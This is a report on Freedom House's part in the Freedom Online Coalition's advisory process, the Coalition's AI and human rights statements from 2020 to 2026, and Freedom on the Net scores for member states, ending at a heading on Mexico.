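# Freedom House and the Freedom Online Coalition on AI and human rights

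## The Coalition, its Advisory Network and the Freedom on the Net index

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. Freedom House is an American non-profit organisation, active since 1941, that researches and campaigns for democracy and human rights. In 2022 it joined the Coalition's Advisory Network, a body of about thirty members from civil society, companies and academia that advises the governments. Freedom House also publishes Freedom on the Net, an annual index of internet freedom that scores many of the Coalition's members. It is hard to establish how far Freedom House's advice has shaped the governments' positions on AI, in large part because of how the Coalition takes advice.

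### The Coalition

Fifteen governments launched the Coalition in The Hague in December 2011, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The fullest account of their motives is *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*, a history by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington. Protesters had used the internet to organise in Iran in 2009 and across the Arab world in 2011, and authoritarian governments had responded with censorship, surveillance and shutdowns. Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, had promised in January 2010 to spend more on internet freedom and to look for partner governments. The founders pledged to "engage together to protect human rights online".

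Two years later, Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the scale of surveillance by the United States, a founding member of the Coalition. Critics still complain that members do at home what they object to abroad, and DFRLab's researchers trace that complaint to the leaks.

By April 2026 the Coalition had 41 members on five continents, with Taiwan as an observer. The United States had formally withdrawn, according to the minutes in the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee 2 25 February 2026* (2026). One government chairs the group for a year at a time and may renew once. The attendance list in the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #11 2025* (2026) shows that Estonia held the chair in 2025 and Switzerland took over for 2026. A Steering Committee of other member governments helps the chair plan the year. A secretariat, the Support Unit, handles daily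 business. Global Partners Digital, a British digital rights organisation, has run it since 2014, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Structure* page. Voluntary grants from some members fund the Support Unit, which had a budget of just over $625,000 in 2022.

The terms of reference of the Freedom Online Coalition (2023) set out how member governments publish their common positions as statements. Any member, or the Advisory Network, can propose a topic. If the chair agrees, one government takes on the drafting and tries to finish within thirty days. The Steering Committee then has a week to comment, after which the draft goes to all members and a "silence procedure" begins. Members normally have fifteen days to object in writing. If none does, the statement is published in the name of the whole Coalition, including any governments that did not respond. If a member objects, the drafters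 can invite governments to opt in, and the statement then lists those that signed.

Neither kind of statement is legally binding. The Coalition is not a legal entity, and its terms do not oblige members to follow its statements. Members promise to report on their own conduct, mainly through the UN's periodic reviews of each country. The chair or the Steering Committee can call for a review of a member that neglects its responsibilities, and the other members can then expel it, though by 2022 they had never used that procedure. Freedom House has asked for regular evaluations of all members. Diplomats can use the agreed language of a statement in UN negotiations, and officials can use it in arguments with other ministries at home.

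People have long disputed how much the Coalition achieves. DFRLab's researchers interviewed officials and campaigners with experience of the Coalition, and reported in 2022 that people regularly described it as "a conceptually important body with disappointing impact". They also noted that much of its diplomatic coordination happens out of public view, which makes this criticism hard to prove or rebut.

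### How outside advice reaches the governments

In the early years, outsiders could contribute fairly freely at the annual conferences and in working groups of officials, companies and campaigners, but some grew frustrated. After the Snowden leaks, one working group seriously discussed state surveillance and drew up recommendations, but the governments did little with them. At their 2016 conference in Costa Rica, the members agreed that they needed a stronger mechanism for involving outsiders, and the Advisory Network started work in 2018.

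The way it chooses its members has changed. Sixty people and organisations applied for the first cohort, and a chartering group of two working-group veterans and three governments made the choice, enlarging the Network from 25 seats to 30 as it did so, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Membership of FOC Advisory Network Announced*. In 2022 and 2024 the sitting members picked the newcomers, after consulting the Steering Committee or its predecessor. The current procedure, in the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Selection Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)*, moves the work to the Support Unit and runs as follows:

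1. The Support Unit publishes an open call. Applicants send a form and a CV, and say whether they are applying for themselves or for an organisation.
2. It assesses them on commitment to the Coalition's values, expertise and likely contribution.
3. It assembles a balanced list. No stakeholder group should hold more than about 40 percent of the seats, each world region has a minimum of between two and four, and women and gender-diverse people should hold at least 40 percent. The Support Unit may depart from these targets if it explains why.
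4. Network members who are not themselves applying comment on the list, and the Steering Committee confirms it.

Governments thus confirm their advisers, although the Network's terms of reference mention only notifying the committee. The change also strengthens an objection that DFRLab's researchers heard in 2022, that an organisation which campaigns on digital rights should not also run the Coalition's secretariat. Members serve two-year terms and may serve no more than two in a row.

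Once seated, members can send the governments proactive advice, which is written advice on a subject the members choose, at any time if they reach consensus. In February 2025, for instance, a member signing as avri (2025) shared the Network's advice on WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of its World Summit on the Information Society, with colleagues at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

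The governments request reactive advice by sending the Network a question, its scope and a deadline. The question is often about a draft statement, and the Network replies through the Support Unit with a short text or comments in the draft. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2026) requires the governments to acknowledge any advice within two working days, give it "due consideration" and later report the outcome, but they need not accept it.

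Proactive advice has required consensus since the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC AN Terms of Reference* (2018). The Coalition's *Advisory Network* page describes reactive advice as consensus-based too, but the terms of reference allow the Network to answer governments' questions either jointly or by passing on individual members' views. Members elect up to three co-chairs each year to run the process. The co-chairs are responsible for staying neutral and making sure that the range of views is represented.

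Advisory Network members can also give advice less formally. At the Coalition's Strategy and Coordination Meetings, which bring officials and advisers together, a member may speak for its own organisation alone. In January 2026 the Steering Committee was considering 9 to 11 July for one of these meetings, straight after the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes FOC Steering Committee 1 28 January 2026* (2026). Members can also offer views on the sidelines of other international conferences, and a single government may approach the Network directly when it wants quick feedback.

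This makes it hard to trace any one member's influence. A consensus text shows at most that up to thirty participants found it acceptable, not who proposed a sentence, who weakened it or who stayed silent. Meetings and bilateral conversations, where Freedom House could speak purely for itself, are the least likely to leave a public document. Written advice is public by default, but the Network or the Steering Committee can decide otherwise, and advice that touches on the governments' internal discussions is as confidential as those governments have decided.

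Freedom House's phrases appearing in Coalition texts would be weak evidence of its influence, because Access Now, Article 19 and the Center for Democracy & Technology have all held seats in the same Network and campaign on many of the same issues in much the same vocabulary. A draft with attributed comments or a first-hand account from someone present at the discussions would be far better evidence.

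### Freedom House's seat

Freedom House's documented membership of the Advisory Network begins in March 2022, when the Network admitted Allie Funk, then a senior research analyst for technology and democracy at Freedom House. She was one of seven new members, who joined 23 continuing ones, according to Media Rights Agenda's notice *FOC Admits New Members to Its 2022-2024 Advisory Network Cohort*. Media Rights Agenda's own director has sat on the Network since it began. When the next cohort formed in May 2024, the Freedom Online Coalition announced six new members and 24 continuing ones. Funk stayed on, and the membership list for the 2024–2026 term gives her affiliation as Freedom House.

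She rose to research director and, according to Freedom House's profile *Allie Funk*, led the organisation's technology and democracy work, including Freedom on the Net, until 2025. So for part of her time on the Network, she represented Freedom House before these governments while also overseeing the index that scored many of them.

The Network's page still listed her in March 2026, after she had left. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2024), which governed that term, had no clause on members who change jobs and allowed a member to send a substitute to a meeting. Under the 2026 rules, a member who changes affiliation loses the seat. A listing is poor evidence of activity, and this one doesn't show whether Freedom House sent someone else in those last months or nobody.

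Freedom House's earliest recorded seat on the Network dates from 2022, though it may have held one before. The Coalition's announcement of the first cohort names only the two interim co-chairs, and Freedom House does not appear in the chartering group that set the Network up. Funk counted as a new member in 2022, which suggests that the organisation had no seat just before, but a new representative of a returning organisation might have counted as new as well. It is also unclear whether Freedom House took part in the working groups that the Coalition ran from 2013 to 2017, because DFRLab's history describes their subjects and troubles but does not list the participants.

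Funk also had a seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, academics and investors to work on free expression and privacy. The Initiative has its own seat on the Advisory Network. Freedom House's profile describes her Advisory Network role in the past tense and her board seat in the present, so she seems to have kept the board seat after her job ended. This overlap also makes influence harder to trace, because an idea could pass from Freedom House to the governments through another organisation's representative.

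### How Freedom House makes the index

Freedom on the Net scores each country from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a freer internet. The score is the sum of the points for 21 questions, which Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* divides into three groups.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to Access | 5 | 25 | Infrastructure, cost, shutdowns, independence of regulators |
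| Limits on Content | 8 | 35 | Blocking, forced removal of material, self-censorship, manipulation of information |
| Violations of User Rights | 8 | 40 | Arrests for online speech, surveillance, limits on encryption, violence, hacking |

Each question is worth between three and six points, and nearly a hundred subquestions guide the scorers. A total of 70 or more makes a country Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free. A country with full marks for access and content would have 60 points, so it would still need 10 of the 40 points for user rights to count as Free. The United States scored 73 in 2026, four points above the top of the Partly Free band.

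Freedom on the Net covers AI in subquestions rather than in a question of its own. These include whether the law forces generative AI systems to restrict lawful material and whether the state uses AI for online surveillance without proper oversight. The surveillance question is worth six points, and AI is only one of the factors that scorers consider under it. A country's total score is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its AI policy. It also does not measure foreign policy, which is most of what the Coalition does. Freedom House rates the conditions that people in a country experience, including those that companies and other private actors create.

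Freedom House used to invite at least one outside researcher or organisation per country to write a full narrative report and propose scores. The authors then met by region to criticise and adjust one another's drafts, and Freedom House staff edited the reports and made a final check of all the scores. For the 2025 edition, under budget constraints, staff researched all 72 countries and reviewed the scores themselves, consulting independent experts on the scores for most countries. They also replaced the full reports with summaries of key developments, and experts looked at only some of those. Freedom House's acknowledgements name six staff contributors, including Funk. The questions and the scale stayed the same, but far fewer outsiders helped apply them, which matters when comparing 2025 scores with earlier ones.

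The 2026 edition came out on 22 October, and *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reported its findings the same day. The edition covers events from June 2025 through May 2026, so a law that took effect in the summer of 2026 does not affect the scores. It keeps the 21 questions but assesses only 38 countries. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) explains that Freedom House chose these countries to span different regions, regime types and forms of internet control, and paused its coverage of the other 34. The most recent score for a Coalition member among those 34 is therefore at least a year old.

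The index also has a formal use inside the Coalition. When a country applies to join, the Support Unit writes a report on its record, and the Freedom Online Coalition's terms of reference list Freedom on the Net first among the independent assessments the unit can draw on. Freedom House's judgement can therefore reach the governments under its own name, without thirty advisers having to agree. However, the terms set no minimum score, and the procedure for reviewing existing members does not mention the index.

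## The Coalition's AI statements and what can be traced to Freedom House

The Coalition's governments published statements on AI in 2020, 2024 and 2025. A fourth text, endorsed by Advisory Network members, followed in July 2026. Freedom House had a seat on the Network when the 2024 and 2025 statements came out. It had no recorded seat in 2020, and it is unclear whether it endorsed the 2026 text.

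### The 2020 statement

In April 2020 the Coalition launched its Task Force on AI and Human Rights, a working group of governments and Advisory Network members. According to the Coalition's *Task Force on AI and Human Rights* page, the Task Force coordinated the drafting of the first AI statement, which the Coalition presented that year at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy.

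The Freedom Online Coalition issued its *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in November 2020 on behalf of all 32 members, including the United States. Its main subject is repression. The governments warned in particular that some states use automated content moderation and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) for unlawful surveillance and censorship, often with tools from private companies.

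They called on states to refrain from using AI for "repressive and authoritarian purposes" in violation of human rights law. This is much weaker than a ban on facial recognition. Police could still scan faces in a crowd if their government considered the practice lawful, and a member could support the statement without changing anything it did at home.

The governments asked for more on AI in the public sector. They said states should assess the impact of their systems on human rights, both before deployment and throughout a system's life. States should publish these assessments wherever possible and let the people most likely to be harmed contribute to them. They should also provide an effective remedy when AI violates someone's rights. On content moderation, the governments wanted more openness about human oversight and about how users can appeal the automated removal of a post. Freedom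 House recommended several of these measures three years later.

### The 2024 statement on governments' own use

The second statement is almost entirely about what governments themselves do with AI. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, announced it in September 2024 at an event alongside the UN General Assembly. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* describes consultation with member states, the Advisory Network and the Task Force, but does not name a lead drafter. The United States may well have led the work, but this is an inference from the fact that Blinken presented the text and the State Department released it.

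The statement has no individual signatures. The State Department's release of the text (Freedom Online Coalition, 2024) lists all 40 countries that were then members, including the United States. Because the Coalition treats silence as consent, a country's presence on the list is weak evidence that its government actively supported the statement.

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) sets out seven measures. They would apply, for example, when a benefits agency wants to buy software that flags suspicious claims.

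1. The agency asks the vendor for documentation of the system's limits and the origin of its data. It tests the vendor's claims in the setting where it plans to use the software.
2. Before deployment, it assesses the risks to human rights, fairness and safety. If the risks are incompatible with human rights, it does not deploy the system.
3. It trains the officials who will act on the output, including in how to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.
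4. Once the system is running, the agency watches for declining performance and unfair effects. If the risks exceed "an acceptable level" and it cannot reduce them enough, it stops using the system as soon as practicable.
5. It discloses the high-risk use to the public and seeks feedback.
6. It tells claimants when the system produces a decision against them, and gives them access to a human official and a remedy.

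The remaining measure is a general duty to comply with international law. This text is the most practical of the Coalition's AI texts because the governments pledge to follow these practices themselves as well as urging others to do so.

It also leaves governments a lot of discretion. It does not define an acceptable level of risk. It lists tests or internal audits for discriminatory bias among the things an assessment "may include", so an agency could skip both. External audits appear only as one possible way to gather feedback on a system already in use. It calls on governments to offer an opt-out from AI-enabled decisions "when appropriate" and a remedy "if appropriate".

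The pledge's largest gap is that it excludes all AI used for national security, which the governments said separate processes would handle better. An intelligence agency's surveillance system would presumably fall outside the pledge. Because the governments did not define national security, one could argue that some of its police and border systems do too.

### The 2025 statement and its signatories

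The third statement updates the first. The Netherlands, Germany and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on the legal rights of civil society, led the drafting as co-chairs of the Task Force. The Freedom Online Coalition launched the statement on 25 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm, Norway.

At the launch, the Dutch cyber ambassador, Ernst Noorman, explained the update partly by citing his country's experience. The Dutch authorities had used a biased system to look for welfare fraud, which seriously affected human rights, and correcting the harm took years. Noorman said the Netherlands now assesses the human rights impact of such systems and keeps a public register of more than a thousand government algorithms, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder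 Action* (2025).

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) contains nineteen calls to action, addressed to governments, institutions and technology companies. Their topics include disinformation, gender equality, local languages, intellectual property and the energy that AI consumes. The statement calls on companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which includes showing that they can reverse or switch off a system that causes unforeseen harm.

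Only some of the calls concern governments' own use of AI. The signatories called on states and others not to develop, deploy or export systems that "can predictably be used to undermine human rights", including those with the potential for arbitrary and unlawful surveillance. Read literally, that covers many ordinary camera networks and data-analysis tools, and it is hard to believe that all the signatories meant to give them up. For high-risk settings, they asked for safeguards including, "where appropriate", risk assessments and human oversight, with procedures for redress and independent evaluation.

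This goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers exports and has no exclusion for national security. But it gives agencies much less guidance on how to buy, test and monitor a system.

Fewer governments endorsed it, too. At the launch, Noorman said 21 countries had endorsed the statement and that it would stay open for more. The published list has 24 countries, plus Taiwan as an observer. ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) also gives 24 and dates the release to July, so the later signatures probably arrived within weeks. Maria Adebahr, the German cyber ambassador, told the audience she thought 21 was a majority of the Coalition. It was half if the Coalition had 42 members, as the lists from before and after the launch suggest.

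The United States did not sign, although it had a seat on the Steering Committee that year. According to the Freedom Online Coalition, the committee's other members were Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ghana, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All of them signed except Ghana, whose head of cybersecurity had spoken on the launch panel in support of the Coalition's work.

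The American absence may not be significant, since eighteen members stayed off the list, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and Norway, which hosted the launch. The use of an opt-in list suggests that at least one member objected to issuing the statement in the whole Coalition's name, but nobody at the launch said which one or why.

### The 2026 statement on the UN dialogue

The fourth text came out in July 2026, when the UN held the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as a joint multistakeholder statement. Members of the new Advisory Network and former members from the 2024–2026 term endorsed it. Media Rights Agenda attributes the statement to the Coalition but mentions no government signatories, so it is unclear whether the 41 governments approved it as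 they approved the 2024 statement. Media Rights Agenda also does not identify the drafters.

The demands are similar to those made in 2020 and 2025. Governments should not use AI, or help others use it, for unlawful surveillance, for censorship or to target journalists and human rights defenders. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026) adds that the statement covers human rights impact assessments, human oversight, access to remedy and independent scrutiny of AI systems. More of the text is about the UN process. The endorsers wanted developing countries and affected communities to have a real say in that process, and the Dialogue to build on existing forums.

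Freedom House had a seat in the 2024–2026 term, so it could have been one of the former members who endorsed the statement, but Media Rights Agenda does not name them.

### ICNL's documented part and Freedom House's

The published accounts of the drafting do not mention Freedom House. The Task Force's page names its leaders but does not list its members, so Freedom House may or may not have attended its monthly meetings. The Coalition thanked no individual organisation when it announced the 2024 statement. At the 2025 launch, Noorman credited the Advisory Network as a whole with an "extremely important" role in strengthening the text and recalled in-person meetings on it, including one at a conference that February. The panel consisted of officials from Estonia, the Netherlands, Germany and Ghana, and one speaker each from Microsoft and ICNL.

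The Network's advice does not help much in tracing the Coalition's AI statements to Freedom House. In its annual report for 2023, the Freedom Online Coalition lists the Network's public proactive advice on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that was under negotiation at the time. It also credits the Network with supporting several Coalition texts that year, including statements on internet shutdowns and surveillance technology. The Network's advice of February 2025 was about the WSIS+20 review, not AI.

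Freedom House certainly had opportunities to contribute, but they are not evidence that it commented on AI. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting Report* (2024) includes minutes of a joint roundtable between governments and the Network at the end of May 2024, less than four months before Blinken announced the second statement. Allie Funk was a member of the Network at the time.

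There is better evidence for ICNL's role. The Coalition lists it as a co-leader of the Task Force, and Noorman said publicly that it had led the 2025 update with the Dutch and German governments. ICNL reports that it "contributed substantively" to the text and helped to build agreement among the states. It has an interest in describing its own work that way, but a government that worked alongside it gave much the same account. These accounts don't show which sentences ICNL wrote, or what it asked for and failed to get.

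No one makes a comparable claim for Freedom House, including Freedom House itself. Its profile of Funk mentions her seat on the Network but no statement that she worked on. She might have commented on every draft without publicizing it, as advisers often do, or she might have left AI to ICNL and concentrated on other subjects.

### Freedom House's 2023 recommendations beside the Coalition's texts

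Without a record of the drafting, we can only compare what Freedom House wanted with what the governments published. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2023), which accompanied that year's Freedom on the Net, contain its fullest list of demands on AI before the 2024 and 2025 statements. The table compares these demands with all three government texts, including the one from 2020, which shows what the Coalition had accepted before Freedom House's recorded membership began.

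| Freedom House, 2023 | Coalition, 2020 | Coalition, 2024 | Coalition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent audits | Continuous evaluation, with no mention of audits | Internal and external audits, both optional | Independent evaluation in high-risk settings |
| Mandatory human rights impact assessments | Impact assessments for public-sector AI | Assessment before any high-risk use, with optional contents | Risk assessments "where appropriate" |
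| Human review as an alternative to AI decisions | Openness about human oversight of content moderation | Human consideration after harm, and some opt-outs | Human oversight in high-risk settings |
| Notice and clear explanations | General transparency | Notice of adverse decisions | Access to information on a system's reasoning |
| Appeal and redress for discrimination | Effective remedy, and openness about content appeals | Remedy with set procedures and timelines, "if appropriate" | Redress procedures, and a call to "explore" enforceable remedies |
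| An EU ban on AI for facial recognition and predictive policing | Concern about facial recognition, but no ban | No mention of either | No mention of either |

Freedom House and the Coalition addressed somewhat different subjects. Freedom House wanted binding laws, with regulators strong enough to enforce them against companies, and it gave content moderation as its example of a decision that needs human review. The Coalition's 2024 statement is a voluntary pledge about the AI that governments buy and use.

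The 2024 statement and Freedom House's recommendations come closest on impact assessments. The statement is in some ways more demanding, because it says governments should keep a system out of use, or withdraw it, after a bad result. It also covers procurement and staff training in far more detail. The two match fairly well on notice and redress too, although the governments attached conditions that Freedom House did not.

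The Coalition's position on audits is clearly weaker than Freedom House's. Freedom House called for governments to "require independent audits", while in 2024 the Coalition's governments accepted internal checks and made outside ones optional. Their 2025 reference to independent evaluation is closer to Freedom House's recommendation, but it is in a list of safeguards that begins with "where appropriate", and they did not say who would carry out the evaluation. Freedom House also wanted the EU to make companies label AI-generated media. In 2025 the Coalition's governments asked for safeguards against AI-driven disinformation but did not mention labels.

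Freedom House and the Coalition's governments differ most on policing. Freedom House urged the negotiators of the EU's AI Act to prohibit AI in facial recognition, real-time biometric identification and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It also wanted all surveillance with AI to be legal, necessary and proportionate. The governments' statements set a looser test, objecting to surveillance that is "arbitrary" or "unlawful", and in 2024 they left out national security entirely. The governments discussed facial recognition at length in 2020, but by 2025, three years after Freedom House took its seat on the Network, their AI statements no longer used the term.

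That weakens the case for crediting Freedom House with the direction of these texts, but does not rule it out. Freedom House addressed its proposed ban to the EU and may never have put it to the Coalition. Or Funk may have argued for it and lost, since it would have been hard to get 40 governments to agree to a ban when many of them have police forces that want the technology.

The matches are no better as evidence. Impact assessments, effective remedies and openness about human oversight were all in the 2020 statement, so the governments did not need Freedom House to suggest them in 2023. Some of the later additions could have come from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Freedom House also drew on. In its 2023 recommendations, Freedom House asked the US government to adopt the Blueprint's protections, including safeguards against algorithmic discrimination and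 requirements for notice and explanation. If American officials did lead the drafting in 2024, they could have taken those ideas directly from the Blueprint. The governments also cited AI principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. Other members of the Network, including ICNL, could have proposed the same measures.

In 2023, Freedom House made four requests of the Coalition by name, none of them about AI: that it become better known, coordinate its diplomacy more closely, widen its Advisory Network and evaluate its own members.

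If Freedom House influenced the AI statements, it most likely did so on the few points that it recommended in 2023 and that the governments had not already accepted in 2020. These are the optional external audits and the notice of adverse decisions in the 2024 text, and the independent evaluation in the 2025 text.

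## Freedom House's demand that the Coalition evaluate its members

Freedom House published its demands about how the Coalition should run itself, so they are much easier to document than its part in the AI statements. The most ambitious was that the Coalition should check whether its members keep their promises. An evaluator the Coalition had hired recommended much the same thing in 2016.

### What Freedom House asked for

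In its recommendations for 2023, Freedom House asked the Coalition to create "an internal mechanism by which member states' activities can be evaluated" against its principles. It also asked member governments to speak up more, publicly and privately, about threats to human rights online, and to make the case for an open internet to governments outside the group. It wanted them to take their work into other forums, such as the G7 and the UN's telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union, and to "diversify and expand" the Advisory Network.

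A year later Freedom House repeated most of this but widened the proposed evaluation to cover members' "laws, policies, and activities". The change matters because a government can keep a repressive law that it rarely enforces, or abuse a law that looks harmless. Freedom House dropped the request about the G7 and the telecoms agency. It also asked the Coalition to "continue to" diversify the Network, so it presumably saw some progress.

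Freedom House did not explain in either year how an evaluation would work, including who would judge the members, how often, whether outsiders would see the results and what would happen to a government that did badly. The word "internal" suggests that governments would review one another, perhaps in private.

Freedom House's 2025 recommendations do not mention the Coalition. This is weak evidence that Freedom House changed its mind, because it removed the whole chapter on international cooperation that had contained the demand. Vesteinsson's main essay for the 2026 edition does not mention the Coalition either, but Freedom House publishes its recommendations separately.

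### The 2016 evaluation and what the Coalition did

As the Coalition approached its fifth anniversary, it commissioned an assessment from Susan Morgan, a consultant who had been the first executive director of the Global Network Initiative. *Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means* (Morgan 2016) draws on interviews with thirty people, ten of them government representatives, and on a group consultation at the Internet Governance Forum in Brazil.

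She found that member governments had to uphold the founding principles, but the Coalition had no way to enforce this. Nearly everyone she interviewed wanted members to have continuing commitments. Officials tended to talk about how hard it was to define the Coalition's work after the Snowden leaks. People outside government were more likely to talk about hypocrisy and questioned whether membership changed anything inside member countries.

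Morgan recommended, as a priority, a complaints process that would let outsiders raise concerns about a member government and require that government to respond. Over the longer term, she wanted a review of each member, possibly every three years, modelled on the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records. The Coalition would have to decide whether a bad review could lead to suspension or removal. She also looked at five similar organisations, including the Open Government Partnership, and found that all five set expectations for their members, with possible consequences for violations.

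Her proposal was more detailed than Freedom House's and came seven years before the 2023 recommendations. If the Coalition introduces regular reviews, Freedom House could claim credit for continuing to press for them, but not for proposing them first.

The Coalition's terms of reference now provide part of what Morgan wanted. They let members review and expel a government that neglects its responsibilities, but another government has to be willing to start that process against a partner. There is no sign of a routine review or a way for outsiders to complain. The Coalition's *Aims and Priorities* lists its working methods as information sharing, diplomatic coordination and advocacy.

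One of the Coalition's aims for 2024 was "to strengthen internal mechanisms". That could have been a response to Freedom House's demand from the previous year, but the phrase is vague enough to cover almost any administrative reform. The three priorities for 2026 in the Coalition's fact sheet do not include evaluating members. The Coalition does not seem to have answered Freedom House publicly.

The Coalition has done more about the Advisory Network. The Network's selection rules now include the regional minimums, and the Swiss chair has promised to improve the engagement of under-represented groups, but the Network has not grown. On outspoken diplomacy, the Coalition does criticise individual countries, but the example in its fact sheet is a 2022 statement on internet shutdowns in Iran, which is not a member.

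### The case against evaluating members

Some of Morgan's interviewees doubted that the Coalition could implement such a system. Reviewing 41 members every three years would mean 13 or 14 reviews a year, and someone would have to study each country's laws and how its police apply them. That would strain the Support Unit's small budget. Morgan suggested that the Coalition could reuse the results of the UN's reviews, which would be cheaper. But those reviews cover every kind of human right, so they may contain little about the internet.

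Diplomacy is a harder problem. Several interviewees warned that a vote to remove a member could cause trouble. Even without a vote, a foreign ministry that needs another country's support at the UN has a reason to judge that country leniently. Morgan also warned that the Coalition's habit of deciding by consensus could block reform. A government that expects a bad review has a strong reason to object to the reviews.

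Evaluation might also deter members. Governments with weak records could leave or decide not to join, and the Coalition would lose whatever influence it has over them. It would probably also become more European, which would make its statements easier for other governments to dismiss. Morgan reports that officials feared compulsory fees would keep out developing countries, but doesn't report a similar worry about reviews. Still, while most interviewees cared more about the quality of the Coalition's members, six of the ten government representatives wanted it to put growth first, so officials would probably take the risk of losing members seriously.

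The risk that evaluation would make members leave depends on the penalty. A review that ends in recommendations gives a government little reason to leave, and every UN member already goes through one, including states far more repressive than any in the Coalition. The threat of expulsion gives a government a stronger reason, but the Coalition may gain little from a member that would rather leave than explain why it shut down the internet.

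One government representative suggested a milder version to Morgan, in which each government would be reviewed periodically and then reaffirm its commitment every few years. A government that no longer wanted to meet the standard could let its membership lapse, so the others would not have to vote it out.

### How the members score

Freedom on the Net is a partial substitute for an evaluation by the Coalition. The table shows the 21 current members that the 2025 edition covers, with scores and bands from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. For changes in score, that list shows only whether each score rose or fell, so the three exact changes come from Freedom House's announcement of the results, *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies Drive 15th Consecutive Year* (2025).

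| Member | Score, 2025 | Band | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 94 | Free | None |
| Estonia | 91 | Free | Down |
| Chile | 87 | Free | Up |
| Costa Rica | 86 | Free | Up |
| Canada | 85 | Free | Down |
| Netherlands | 84 | Free | Up |
| Japan | 78 | Free | None |
| France | 76 | Free | None |
| United Kingdom | 76 | Free | Down |
| Australia | 75 | Free | Down |
| Germany | 74 | Free | Down 3 |
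| Italy | 74 | Free | Down |
| Armenia | 72 | Free | Down |
| Argentina | 71 | Free | None |
| Georgia | 70 | Free | Down 4 |
| South Korea | 65 | Partly Free | Down |
| Colombia | 64 | Partly Free | Down |
| Ghana | 64 | Partly Free | Down |
| Mexico | 61 | Partly Free | None |
| Tunisia | 59 | Partly Free | Down |
| Kenya | 58 | Partly Free | Down 6 |

Of the 21 Coalition members in the index, 15 are rated Free and none is rated Not Free, so the members are on the whole much freer than the other countries. But 13 of them lost points, compared with 14 of the other 51 countries. This is partly because countries near the bottom have few points left to lose. China's score, for example, has stayed at 9. Even so, the Coalition's governments promise to protect freedom online, and more of them lost points than gained them.

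The other 20 members do not appear, and the 2026 edition covers even fewer countries. The 20 include Switzerland, which chairs the Coalition, and the Maldives, which has the lowest score of any member in Freedom in the World, Freedom House's broader index of political rights and civil liberties. An evaluation by the Coalition would at least have to include every member.

### Kenya, Georgia and Germany

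Kenya's score fell from 64 to 58, the steepest fall of any country in the 2025 edition. In June 2024 Kenyans protested across the country, and online under the hashtag #RejectFinanceBill, against tax rises in a finance bill. On 25 June internet connections failed for about seven hours. Telecoms companies blamed undersea cables, but several technical analyses suggested that the authorities had deliberately restricted access. The authorities also arrested hundreds of people in connection with the protests, including digital activists.

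Freedom House's *Kenya* shows which of the index's 21 questions lost points, and why.

| Subject of the question | Before | After | Freedom House's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State control over connections | 6 | 4 | Disruptions during the protests that appeared intentional |
| Ability to organise online | 6 | 5 | The crackdown on the protests |
| Punishment for online activity | 4 | 3 | Arrests of digital activists |
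| Companies' handling of user data | 4 | 3 | A report that a mobile provider gave security agencies customer data without legal oversight |
| Violence and intimidation | 2 | 1 | A rise in abductions and disappearances linked to online activity |

Kenya's national human rights commission documented 82 abductions and disappearances between June and December 2024, mostly of people who had criticised the authorities. The number rose sharply in December, after AI-generated pictures of President William Ruto in a coffin spread online. Some protesters had also used AI chatbots to help them analyse the finance bill.

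Kenya is a longtime member of the Coalition and once hosted its annual conference. The Coalition's terms allowed the chair to call for a review after the shutdown, but Kenya was still a member in April 2026. A regular review would not have needed another government to start it.

Georgia lost four points, the largest fall among the Free countries. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) describes a law requiring foreign-funded civil society groups and online media to register with the government. Police also raided two Atlantic Council researchers who had studied online influence operations in the country. In February 2025, parliament introduced jail terms of up to 45 days for insulting public officials. Georgia's score of 70 was the lowest that still counts as Free, and the country dropped to Partly Free in the 2026 edition.

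Germany, which helped lead the drafting of the Coalition's 2025 AI statement, lost three points on its Freedom House score. The authorities used laws against insult and hate speech to prosecute people who had made memes about politicians. But Freedom House also cited intimidation of journalists by the far right and cyberattacks on a political party by hackers with ties to the Russian state. Because the total score combines these, a Coalition review would have to separate what the German government did from what others did to people in Germany.

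### Mexico's law on AI-generated images and voices

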